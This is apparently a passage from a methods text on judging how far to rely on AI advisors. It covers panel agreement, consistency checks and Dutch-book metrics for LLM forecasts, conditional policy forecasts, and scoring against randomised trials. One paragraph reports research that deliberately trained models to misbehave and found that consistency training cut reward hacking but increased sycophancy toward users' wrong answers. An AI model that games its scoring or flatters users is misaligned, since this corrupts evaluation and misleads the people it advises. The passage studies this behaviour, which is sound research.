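An independent panel can help an evaluator estimate how often an advisor is right, which she needs to know to judge how much reliance is appropriate. In the earlier finance ministry example, the verdict on the analyst depended on whether the advisor was right in 30% or 60% of their political disagreements. Suppose a panel picks the right side in 80% of those cases, and its errors are independent of the advisor's. If the advisor is right 30% of the time, the panel will side with it in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of cases. If the advisor is right 60% of the time, the panel will side with it in 56%. The evaluator can observe how often the panel agrees with the advisor and use that rate to estimate the advisor's accuracy.

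She may not need to know how accurate the panel is, because the verdict depends on whether the advisor is right more than half the time. If the panel is better than chance, and equally reliable whether the advisor or the analyst is right, it will side with the advisor more than half the time only if the advisor is right more than half the time. But she needs more cases than she would with real outcomes, about 2.8 times as many for the same precision if the panel is 80% accurate.

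Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose the advisor is right only 30% of the time, but the panel repeats half of its mistakes instead of a fifth. The panel then sides with the advisor in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% of cases. An evaluator who assumes independent errors would put the advisor's accuracy at 65% and tell the analyst to follow it every time.

Peer scores are less reliable for judging a particular person, especially from few answers. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and real grades to study students who grade one another's work. Each student typically grades three to six pieces of work for each of about ten assignments. Most standard peer prediction payments measured how well a student graded less accurately than simple baselines did. The payments that measured it best were also highly vulnerable to strategic grading,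 although adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some of them in both respects. Wang and colleagues had better results, but they were selecting a group of good forecasters, so mistakes about individuals mattered less.

A good peer score also doesn't show that someone used advice well. Suppose a person moves her forecast from 40% to 60% after an advisor says 80%, and the panel's median is 70%. Her squared distance from the panel falls from 0.09 to 0.01. If the panel worked without the advisor, this is some evidence that the advice helped her. If the panel consulted the same advisor, the drop may show only that she and the panel both moved towards the advice. Someone who stayed at 40% because she had noticed a mistake in the advice would then appear to under-rely on it.

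An evaluator using peer scores in a reliance experiment should collect the panel's forecasts separately, without giving the panel access to the advisor, and ask participants why they followed or rejected the advice. She should also avoid paying participants for agreeing with others who use the same advisor, since that would give them a reason to rely on it more.

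## Testing an advisor for contradictions

An evaluator who has neither outcomes nor an independent panel can still compare an advisor's answers with each other. Suppose an advisor gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, and the evaluator can tell before the first match.

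Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define such a test formally. A consistency check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers. Whenever P holds among the questions, Q has to hold among their true answers. An advisor f passes the check if, for all questions x₁, …, xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". The evaluator must be able to verify both relations, but she doesn't need to know any of the true answers. One violation proves the advisor is inconsistent, but proving that it never violates a check is usually infeasible.

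### Chess, forecasts and the law

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so it shouldn't change the rating. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. Deliberately searching for large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a test on random questions can miss many failures even when it finds a low failure rate.

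The language models of 2023 did far worse on forecasts. The table shows how often their violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Two wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sprint records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

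The researchers tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

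*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten checks on forecasts. Four of the main ones are below.

| Check | Rule | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A 0.7, B 0.6, both 0.2 |
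| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |

Betting provides a common unit for measuring an advisor's contradictions, which is the amount the advisor would be certain to lose. Suppose an advisor gives a recession a probability of 0.6 and "no recession" a probability of 0.5. If it stands by these numbers, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a recession, and 0.50 for one that pays 1 if there isn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 1.10 and pays out 1.00, because exactly one ticket wins, so the advisor loses 0.10 whether or not there is a recession.

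A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if the betting test finds no Dutch book, then no other test of probabilistic consistency can find a fault in the same answers.

With fixed prices, the seller could make unlimited profits simply by betting more. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a trader who replaces the advisor's probabilities with consistent ones and earns the resulting improvement in the log score. Their arbitrage metric is the largest improvement the trader can guarantee. If the advisor gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the metric is

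−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader's best replacements are about 0.55 and 0.45, which improve the total log score by 0.010 whether or not there is a recession. Paleka and colleagues count an improvement of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The metric penalises the same gap more heavily when a probability is near 0 or 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.10 away from 1, but the improvement for that pair is 0.057.

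### What newer models do

Contradictions remain common. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for linked forecasts about next-day share returns. Each model answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of share and date, in separate sessions. The researchers measured the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.05 in the recession example. At least one forecast has to move by this much before the whole set is consistent. The measure averaged 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for the most consistent model,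 GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 (about 20 points) for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared the probabilities that models gave to different outcomes of the same event, reports excellent consistency for most models. Irrelevant remarks from the user increased contradictions, and "my gut says the probability is around 70%" increased them much more than a mention of having had coffee. Since people usually ask one question at a time and add remarks of their own, an evaluator should test the advisor that way.

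The test also works on questions that nobody can score yet. For share returns two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times its next-day figure.

### Whether consistent advisors forecast better

Paleka and colleagues compared the arbitrage metric with Brier scores across models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another they generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means models with larger contradictions also forecast worse.

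| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the last row, a model's score on a general knowledge test predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as its overall consistency did. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models do better at both. Conditional probability is the exception, with correlations well above those for general knowledge, although few models were tested.

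Paleka and colleagues also released 900 questions that resolve by 2028, from which they built 3,000 consistency checks. One check covers whether the United States will pass a certain law, whether Canada will adopt a certain policy, and whether both will happen. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this set as a stand-in for long-range accuracy. They had trained a small model on the outcomes of about 50,000 news questions, which made it more accurate on later events. In their detailed results, its average arbitrage score on the 2028 set fell by 15%, although they claim 44% in their main text. Its negation score rose by 46%, so an evaluator who used only the negation check would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

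Andrews and Sarkar found the strongest link so far, a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and Brier scores across their 15 models. Consistency clearly distinguished 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, while Brier scores on the same questions distinguished 32. This faster separation is useful because comparing models by outcomes can take hundreds of resolved questions. But the study covers only share returns, and some of the models may have seen those returns in training, which could have made them both more accurate and more consistent.

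Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that removing an advisor's contradictions will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts until they largely passed particular consistency checks, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks. Yuan and colleagues made the smallest changes needed to make GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent, which improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score worsened by 4.0%.

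The researchers had more success when they trained a small model to read the reasoning behind all the linked forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. When the researchers stopped rewarding consistency during training, more contradictions remained but accuracy improved just as much. The benefit seems to come from comparing the evidence behind related answers, and contradictions are useful mainly because they show where to compare.

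### Consistent and wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can construct a Dutch book against that forecaster. An advisor that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

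The more consistent of two advisors may be the worse one. Suppose the best-informed estimate of the chance of a recession is 20%. One advisor gives 90% for a recession and 10% for none, which is consistent. Another gives 25% and 85%, which add up to 110%. The second advisor contradicts itself, but both of its estimates are far closer to the best-informed ones.

Passing a check is weaker evidence that an advisor is reliable once developers train advisors to pass it. Suppose 80% of reliable advisors and 40% of unreliable ones pass, and an evaluator starts by giving an advisor a 50% chance of being reliable. A pass raises that probability to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If training raises the pass rates to 95% and 90%, a pass raises it only to 51%.

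Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to be consistent, because many faults only show up when several answers are compared. They add that training should also reward correct answers, since a model could otherwise pass the consistency checks trivially. Improving on one check may also worsen results on others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

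Training for agreement can also reinforce a fault that is already consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency training methods to them. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but tended to increase sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for agreement removes intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones. They also found that training models on their own outputs, without selecting for agreement, explained much of the reduction in reward hacking.

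An evaluator should therefore keep some kinds of check secret from the developers and write new questions for each test.

### How far to lower reliance

An evaluator who finds an apparent contradiction should first check whether both answers could be true. "There will be a recession before 2029" and "there will be no recession in 2028" are compatible, because there could be a recession in 2027 and none in 2028.

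The evaluator should then ask each question several times in separate sessions and average the answers. Averaging ten runs reduced GPT-5.1's squared negation error by 76% and improved its Brier score by 6.6%. It helped GPT-OSS-120B much less, because that model gave identical answers 95% of the time. If averaging removes the contradictions, users can rely on the average more than on any single answer.

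A remaining contradiction may not affect the decision. With the earlier payoffs, where failing to prepare is five times as bad as preparing needlessly, the ministry should prepare whenever the chance of a recession exceeds one in six. If the advisor's answers imply both 60% and 50%, the ministry should prepare either way, but if they imply 20% and 10%, only the 20% figure favours preparing, so the ministry needs other evidence before it acts on either.

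To decide how much weight the advice deserves, the evaluator needs the typical gap over many pairs of questions. Let g be the difference between the probability the advisor gives an event and the probability implied by its answer to the opposite question. If both answers have errors with standard deviation a and correlation r, and neither is systematically too high or too low, the average of g² is 2a²(1 − r). Therefore

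a² = average g² ÷ (2(1 − r))

For GPT-5.1, the average g² was 0.047. If the errors in the two answers are independent, a² is 0.023. The errors of the analyst in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.2. If they are independent of the advisor's errors, the best weight for its advice is 0.04 ÷ 0.063 = 0.63. If the advisor's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight falls to 0.46. The evaluator can't observe this correlation, because a mistake that shifts both implied probabilities equally leaves no gap between them. The best weight is therefore at most 0.63, unless the advisor's two errors tend to go in opposite directions. An analyst who still gave the advice a weight of 0.8, which suited a more accurate advisor, would be over-relying on it.

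This calculation lowers reliance on both answers equally, but resolved questions can show that one kind of answer should be relied on less. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. Both sets concerned the same events, so the difference of 0.025 must come from larger errors on the opposites. If the errors are independent, the average squared error is 0.011 for the original questions and 0.036 for the opposites, which gives best weights of 0.78 and 0.53. Most of the reduction in reliance should therefore apply to the answers to the opposite questions.

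If there is no such record, the evaluator can compare the advisor's reasons. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% improves both forecasts if the correct figures are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. If the forecaster's reasons include recent polls for only one forecast, the user should rely less on the other. If the reasons don't favor either forecast, the midpoint is a sensible compromise.

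A chess player who ignored Leela because it contradicts itself would usually choose worse moves. Fluri and colleagues regard such contradictions as a major barrier to trusting models with critical decisions, but that is too strict as a general rule if advice is judged by expected payoff. People contradict themselves too, so the evaluator should put the same linked questions to the person receiving the advice. If that person's answers have larger gaps than the advisor's, it may be best to give the advice more weight.

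In a reliance experiment, the evaluator should also record which answers each participant saw. Only those who saw both linked answers, or heard how often the advisor contradicts itself, had a reason to give the advice less weight.

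## Policy advice, where the alternative is never observed

In 2017 New Jersey began giving judges a statistical assessment of each defendant's risk to help them decide whom to detain before trial. Pretrial detention then fell sharply, but no one can observe how many people the state would have detained under the old system. Such tools also often arrive alongside other reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work, and Liu and colleagues warn that their effects are hard to separate.

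Suppose the council in the earlier example had adopted the congestion charge, and traffic had fallen by 10% instead of the 15% the advisor predicted. The forecast could still have been about right if traffic would otherwise have grown by 5%. Advice can also change the outcome people later use to judge it. If an advisor warns of a bank run and the government prevents it by guaranteeing all deposits, the warning looks like a false alarm. A city may also measure traffic when its council's goal is cleaner air.

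### Sound overrides that look like under-reliance

*Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes three errors that arise when evaluators score reliance against recorded outcomes: poor proxies, intervention effects and selective labels. Each can make a sound decision to overrule an AI look like under-reliance.

A proxy is poor when it misses much of what the decision-maker cares about. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, to help social workers judge the child's risk of abuse. Social workers told researchers that they sometimes overrode it because they were concerned with whether the child was in danger now. Suppose they override 100 of its warnings, and 40 of those children later enter foster care, but only 10 were in immediate danger at the time. The workers under-relied on the tool 40 times if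 the measure is foster care, but only 10 times if it is the immediate danger they were asked to assess.

Similarly, pretrial tools often rate young defendants as high-risk because they are more likely to be arrested again, but judges sometimes release them because they see youth as a reason for leniency. Re-arrest is also a doubtful measure of danger to the public, since police make some unwarranted arrests and miss many crimes. Even so, the judge may be wrong to override the tool. Guerdan and colleagues note that a tool trained on a poor proxy may still catch real cases that people overlook.

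Intervention effects arise because decisions change outcomes. Suppose a child in a certain kind of family has a 40% chance of serious harm if nobody helps, and a 10% chance if a social worker steps in. If social workers have always helped such families, the records show a 10% rate, and a tool trained on those records will rate the families as low-risk. A worker who trusts the rating and closes the file leaves the child with a 40% risk. If she overrides it and helps, no serious harm follows in 90% of cases, and the record then seems to confirm that she should have trusted the tool.

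With selective labels, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases him. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants as high-risk. Judges release 400 of them based on information the tool doesn't have, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, and 20% of those are re-arrested. Of the 600 detained, 50% would have been re-arrested if released. An evaluator who applies the 20% rate to everyone concludes that judges detained 480 people needlessly on the tool's advice, when the true number is 300. Earlier research that Guerdan and colleagues cite found that human decisions predict outcomes better than they first appear to, once researchers correct for this bias.

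Laboratory studies of reliance mostly avoid these problems by asking people about house prices, the nutrients in food or forest cover, questions whose answers have not been altered by an earlier decision. Their results may therefore not carry over to courts and welfare offices.

One partial remedy is to randomly choose which officials see the advice, then compare average outcomes between the two groups. This shows whether access to the advice helped, without anyone having to know what would have happened in any individual case. But it can't show which overrides were sound, and it reveals little about the quality of advice that people ignore. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly gave caseworkers a tool for choosing employment programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely disregarded its recommendations.

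### Why two conditional forecasts don't measure an effect

Someone seeking advice on a mask mandate might ask an advisor to forecast how many people will die if the government introduces one and how many will die if it doesn't. Karger and colleagues explain that the difference between the two forecasts doesn't measure the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe, and so a mandate is also evidence of a severe epidemic.

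Suppose a severe and a mild winter are equally likely. Without a mandate, 400,000 people will die in a severe winter and 200,000 in a mild one, and a mandate would cut either figure by 10%. The government will impose one with probability 80% if the winter is severe and 20% if it is mild. A mandate therefore makes it 80% likely that the winter is severe, and its absence makes it 80% likely that the winter is mild:

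Expected deaths given a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000

Expected deaths given no mandate: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000

Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the mandate kills 84,000 people. In fact it would save 40,000 lives in a severe winter and 20,000 in a mild one, or 30,000 on average. The last section's consistency checks don't catch this error because the two forecasts are consistent with each other. Scoring the forecasts against the outcome doesn't catch it either. If the government imposes a mandate, deaths will average 324,000, so an advisor who gave that figure will expect a better score than one who gave the figure the minister needed, 270,000.

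Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters for expected deaths without any sudden change of policy, and then if the policy took effect immediately, with all else equal in the short run. Forecasters no longer have to imagine the political circumstances that would produce a mandate. In the example, they would compare 300,000 deaths with 270,000 and get the right answer. The word "immediately" matters because if the mandate began in a year, forecasters would also have to predict the conditions at that time.

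The baseline needs equal care, because a forecast of how many people will die includes the chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. If that chance is 20% and doesn't depend on how severe the winter is, the baseline falls from 300,000 deaths to 294,000, and the policy's apparent effect shrinks from 30,000 lives saved to 24,000. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking how many people will die if the government does not adopt the policy immediately.

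### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

Better wording makes the question clearer, but there is still no outcome to score forecasts against. Karger and colleagues therefore used reciprocal scoring in their second study, in the summer of 2020. This method pays forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast. Two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. They worked without seeing one another's forecasts for the first four days.

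The first column of the table shows the reductions in deaths that the study lists, and the second shows the reductions calculated by subtracting each policy's median forecast from the median baseline of 285,000.

| Policy | Listed reduction | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle (mask mandate, stay-at-home order, free masks) | 48,000 | 48,812 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
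| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle (school closures, vaccine prize, contact tracing) | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Producing and distributing free masks | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,746 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
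| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The short-term bundle ranks first and the stay-at-home order second under both methods of calculation, but the lower rankings depend on the method. The forecasters also expected the policies' effects to overlap. In the first column, the three parts of the short-term bundle add up to 64,750 lives, well above the 48,000 for the bundle itself. All the estimates describe what a policy would add to the situation in 2020, when many places already had local rules, so a low figure for a federal ban on large gatherings doesn't mean that such gatherings were safe.

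The two teams' estimates for 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results, but the teams were paid for predicting each other's estimates. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

The baseline forecasts could be checked against official counts, and they were much too low. About 379,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, with a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000, but the toll had reached 317,000 by the end of September. If a policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, forecasters who underestimate the epidemic will also underestimate the lives it saves. The ranking could still be correct, since this error would shrink every estimate together.

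Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with research published by late 2021. A study of 114 regions in Europe found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings match the forecasts. Other analyses found little evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also ranked near the bottom. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. A government following the forecasts would most likely have tried that policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most American orders. That may be so, but a mismatch is easy to explain away when the later studies concern slightly different policies. Those studies are also observational, so they can't establish which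 forecasts were correct.

### Predicting trials before anyone has seen the results

A randomised trial removes the problem with the mask forecasts. If a coin toss decided which regions had a mandate, severe and mild winters would be equally common in both groups, and the difference in average deaths would measure the effect. A trial that researchers have registered but not yet published is therefore the closest thing to an answer key for policy advice. The evaluator asks the advisor to predict the effect, then compares the prediction with the published result.

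People have forecast the results of experiments for years, with mixed success. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an online experiment. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, but 96% of the experts did worse individually than the average. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative, though forecasters overestimated effects. Expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate, so an official who chose an adviser on those grounds would not get better forecasts.

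A predictor should also have to beat a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies in which behavioural scientists had predicted the results of experiments.

Language models had matched human experts on at least one forecasting task by 2024. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. According to *The AI interviewer*, however, a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect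 of another. Policy-makers often need to know about interactions, for instance when they ask whether a programme works better for the poor.

The newest and most relevant test is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which covers 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them randomised trials. Vivalt gave models each study's registration or analysis plan, but no internet access, and had them predict the size of the study's effects. Each model was scored only on results released after its training data ended.

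To compare effects on income, school attendance and other outcomes, Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ on each outcome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Always predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

Part of every error comes from the trial, because a trial estimates an effect from a limited sample. If the true effect is τ, the trial's standard error is SE and the forecast is f, then the expected squared gap between the forecast and the published result is

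(f − τ)² + SE²

Subtracting SE² therefore estimates how far the forecast was from the true effect. The table shows average squared errors for papers released since May 2026, weighting each paper equally. The right-hand column covers only the questions for which Vivalt knew the standard error.

| Forecaster | 862 questions, unadjusted | 538 questions, trial noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
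| Average effect in other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

On the 538 questions, noise in the trials accounted for almost two fifths of Astra's apparent error. The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. The ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the result did so 75% to 83% of the time for every model except GPT-5.1, whose ranges did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so users have a reason to rely on them less.

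An evaluator needs human forecasts of the same questions to judge reliance, and Vivalt had none. Suppose an official predicts effects about as well as someone who uses the average from other papers, with a squared error of 0.0323 compared with Astra's 0.0145, and her errors are independent of Astra's. The best weight for Astra's forecast, using the formula for combining two estimates, is then 0.0323 ÷ (0.0323 + 0.0145) = 0.69. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.85.

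The evaluator can measure how much weight the official actually gives the AI's advice by running a judge-advisor experiment on trials that are still under way. The published results will then show how large the official's and the AI's errors usually are, and whether the official revised their estimates more when the advice was better. Suitable trials are not hard to find. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of the effects of untested social programmes, has gathered 76,313 predictions about 150 studies. But the evaluator should measure sample size in trials rather than questions, because results within one trial aren't independent.

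A megastudy comes closest to the choice a government faces. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines it as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, using the same objectively measured outcome. An advisor can rank the treatments in advance, much as Karger and colleagues' forecasters ranked the COVID-19 policies, and the results show how good the ranking was.

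### From trials to untested policies

An advisor's success at predicting trials is good evidence that its advice is reliable on policies that resemble those trials, such as a change in the wording of a welfare office's letters, but weaker evidence that its advice is reliable on a national carbon tax. Researchers can give cash to a thousand households without changing prices, but a government that gives cash to everyone may raise rents. The usual kind of trial would not reveal that effect, so an advisor could predict such trials perfectly and still miss it.

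Vivalt's sample also favours questions that are easy to forecast. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the study plans, only about a tenth had a published result that matched closely enough to use. Forecasts tended to be better when the plan was detailed, and a policy under debate rarely comes with a detailed plan. Accuracy may also vary by subject. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test of GPT-4 on 319 published field experiments. The model picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies that were about gender or set outside the West.

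Even past trials of the same programme are an uncertain guide to its effects in a new place. Vivalt used earlier data on 635 evaluations of development programmes to predict each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, larger than Astra's on the newer papers, although the samples differ too much for a strict comparison.

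Some developers instead test an advisor by checking whether it can imitate people's survey answers. This is a poor substitute because an effect is a difference between two averages, and a simulation can get both averages nearly right but the difference wrong. Suppose average support for a climate policy is 60 points without a campaign and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 70 and 72 is ten points too high on both figures but gets the effect exactly right. One that gives 61 and 60 is within two points on both, but a minister relying on it would conclude that the campaign backfires.

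In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on eleven climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard statistical models fitted to the human data, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they said they believed. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and at least 0.39 in the simulations. Governments usually want to change behaviour, so evaluators should choose trials that measured it.

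Researchers can score forecasts of the effects of real policies that nobody randomised by estimating what would have happened without them. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) did this for five policy events on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A statistical model, fitted to data from the days before each policy, projected activity without the policy. If actual activity was more than 20% above or below the projection, the answer was "increase" or "decrease", and otherwise "stable". Language models and twelve people familiar with Weibo's fact-checking system then answered 40 such questions from the same information.

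The correct answers depend on the projection. If activity averages 118 and the model projects 100, the correct answer is "stable", but if a slightly different model projects 95, it is "increase". The researchers also chose the 20% threshold after seeing how many questions would fall into each category. Five policies are also a small sample, no matter how many questions are asked about them. An evaluator who builds an answer key like this should score reliance under several reasonable projections and check whether the conclusion changes.

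The weight for untested policies is therefore a matter of judgment, but a range is still useful. If Astra's squared error were four times as large on such policies as on trials, and the official's twice as large, the best weight would fall from 0.69 to 0.53. In either case, an official who gave the forecast a weight of 0.6 would be close to right, and one who gave it 0.1 would be under-relying.

### Disagreeing about effects and disagreeing about goals

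A councillor thinks a congestion charge would cut traffic by 5%. An advisor predicts 15% and recommends the charge. The councillor raises her estimate to 12%, but votes against the charge because it would fall hardest on night-shift workers who have no bus home. An evaluator who records only whether she accepted the recommendation would conclude that she under-relied on the advisor. But she moved 7 of the 10 percentage points toward the advisor's forecast, giving it a weight of 0.7, which may be close to ideal. She rejected the advisor's view of which burdens are acceptable, and no trial result could show that she was wrong to do so.

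Guerdan and colleagues ask for tests that separate these two kinds of override. They warn that an organisation that mistakes a dispute about the goal for distrust of the prediction may press its staff to follow a tool designed for the wrong goal. The judges who released young defendants may have fully accepted the forecast of re-arrest and still thought that a teenager deserved more leniency, in which case training them to trust the tool would not address their reason for overriding it.

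The evaluator can separate the councillor's estimate from her goals by asking for numbers as well as a vote. Before and after reading the advice, she states how much she expects the charge to reduce traffic and the smallest reduction that would make it worthwhile to her. If her threshold stays at 20% and her revised estimate is 12%, her vote against the charge follows from her own goals and that estimate, and only the estimate enters the reliance score. If her threshold drops to 10% after she reads the recommendation, the advisor has influenced what she is willing to accept. She may have learned a relevant fact, such as that shift workers would be exempt, or she may have deferred to the advisor. The evaluator should ask her which, and report the change without scoring it.

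A second test gives every participant the same goal. Participants consider programmes from unpublished trials and earn a point for each correct decision under a fixed rule, such as "adopt the programme if it raises school attendance by at least two percentage points". Rejecting the advice can then only reflect a different belief about the effect or a mistake in applying the rule. Once the results appear, the evaluator can calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss. In a real decision, she would drop the rule and let officials apply their own priorities to the same forecasts.

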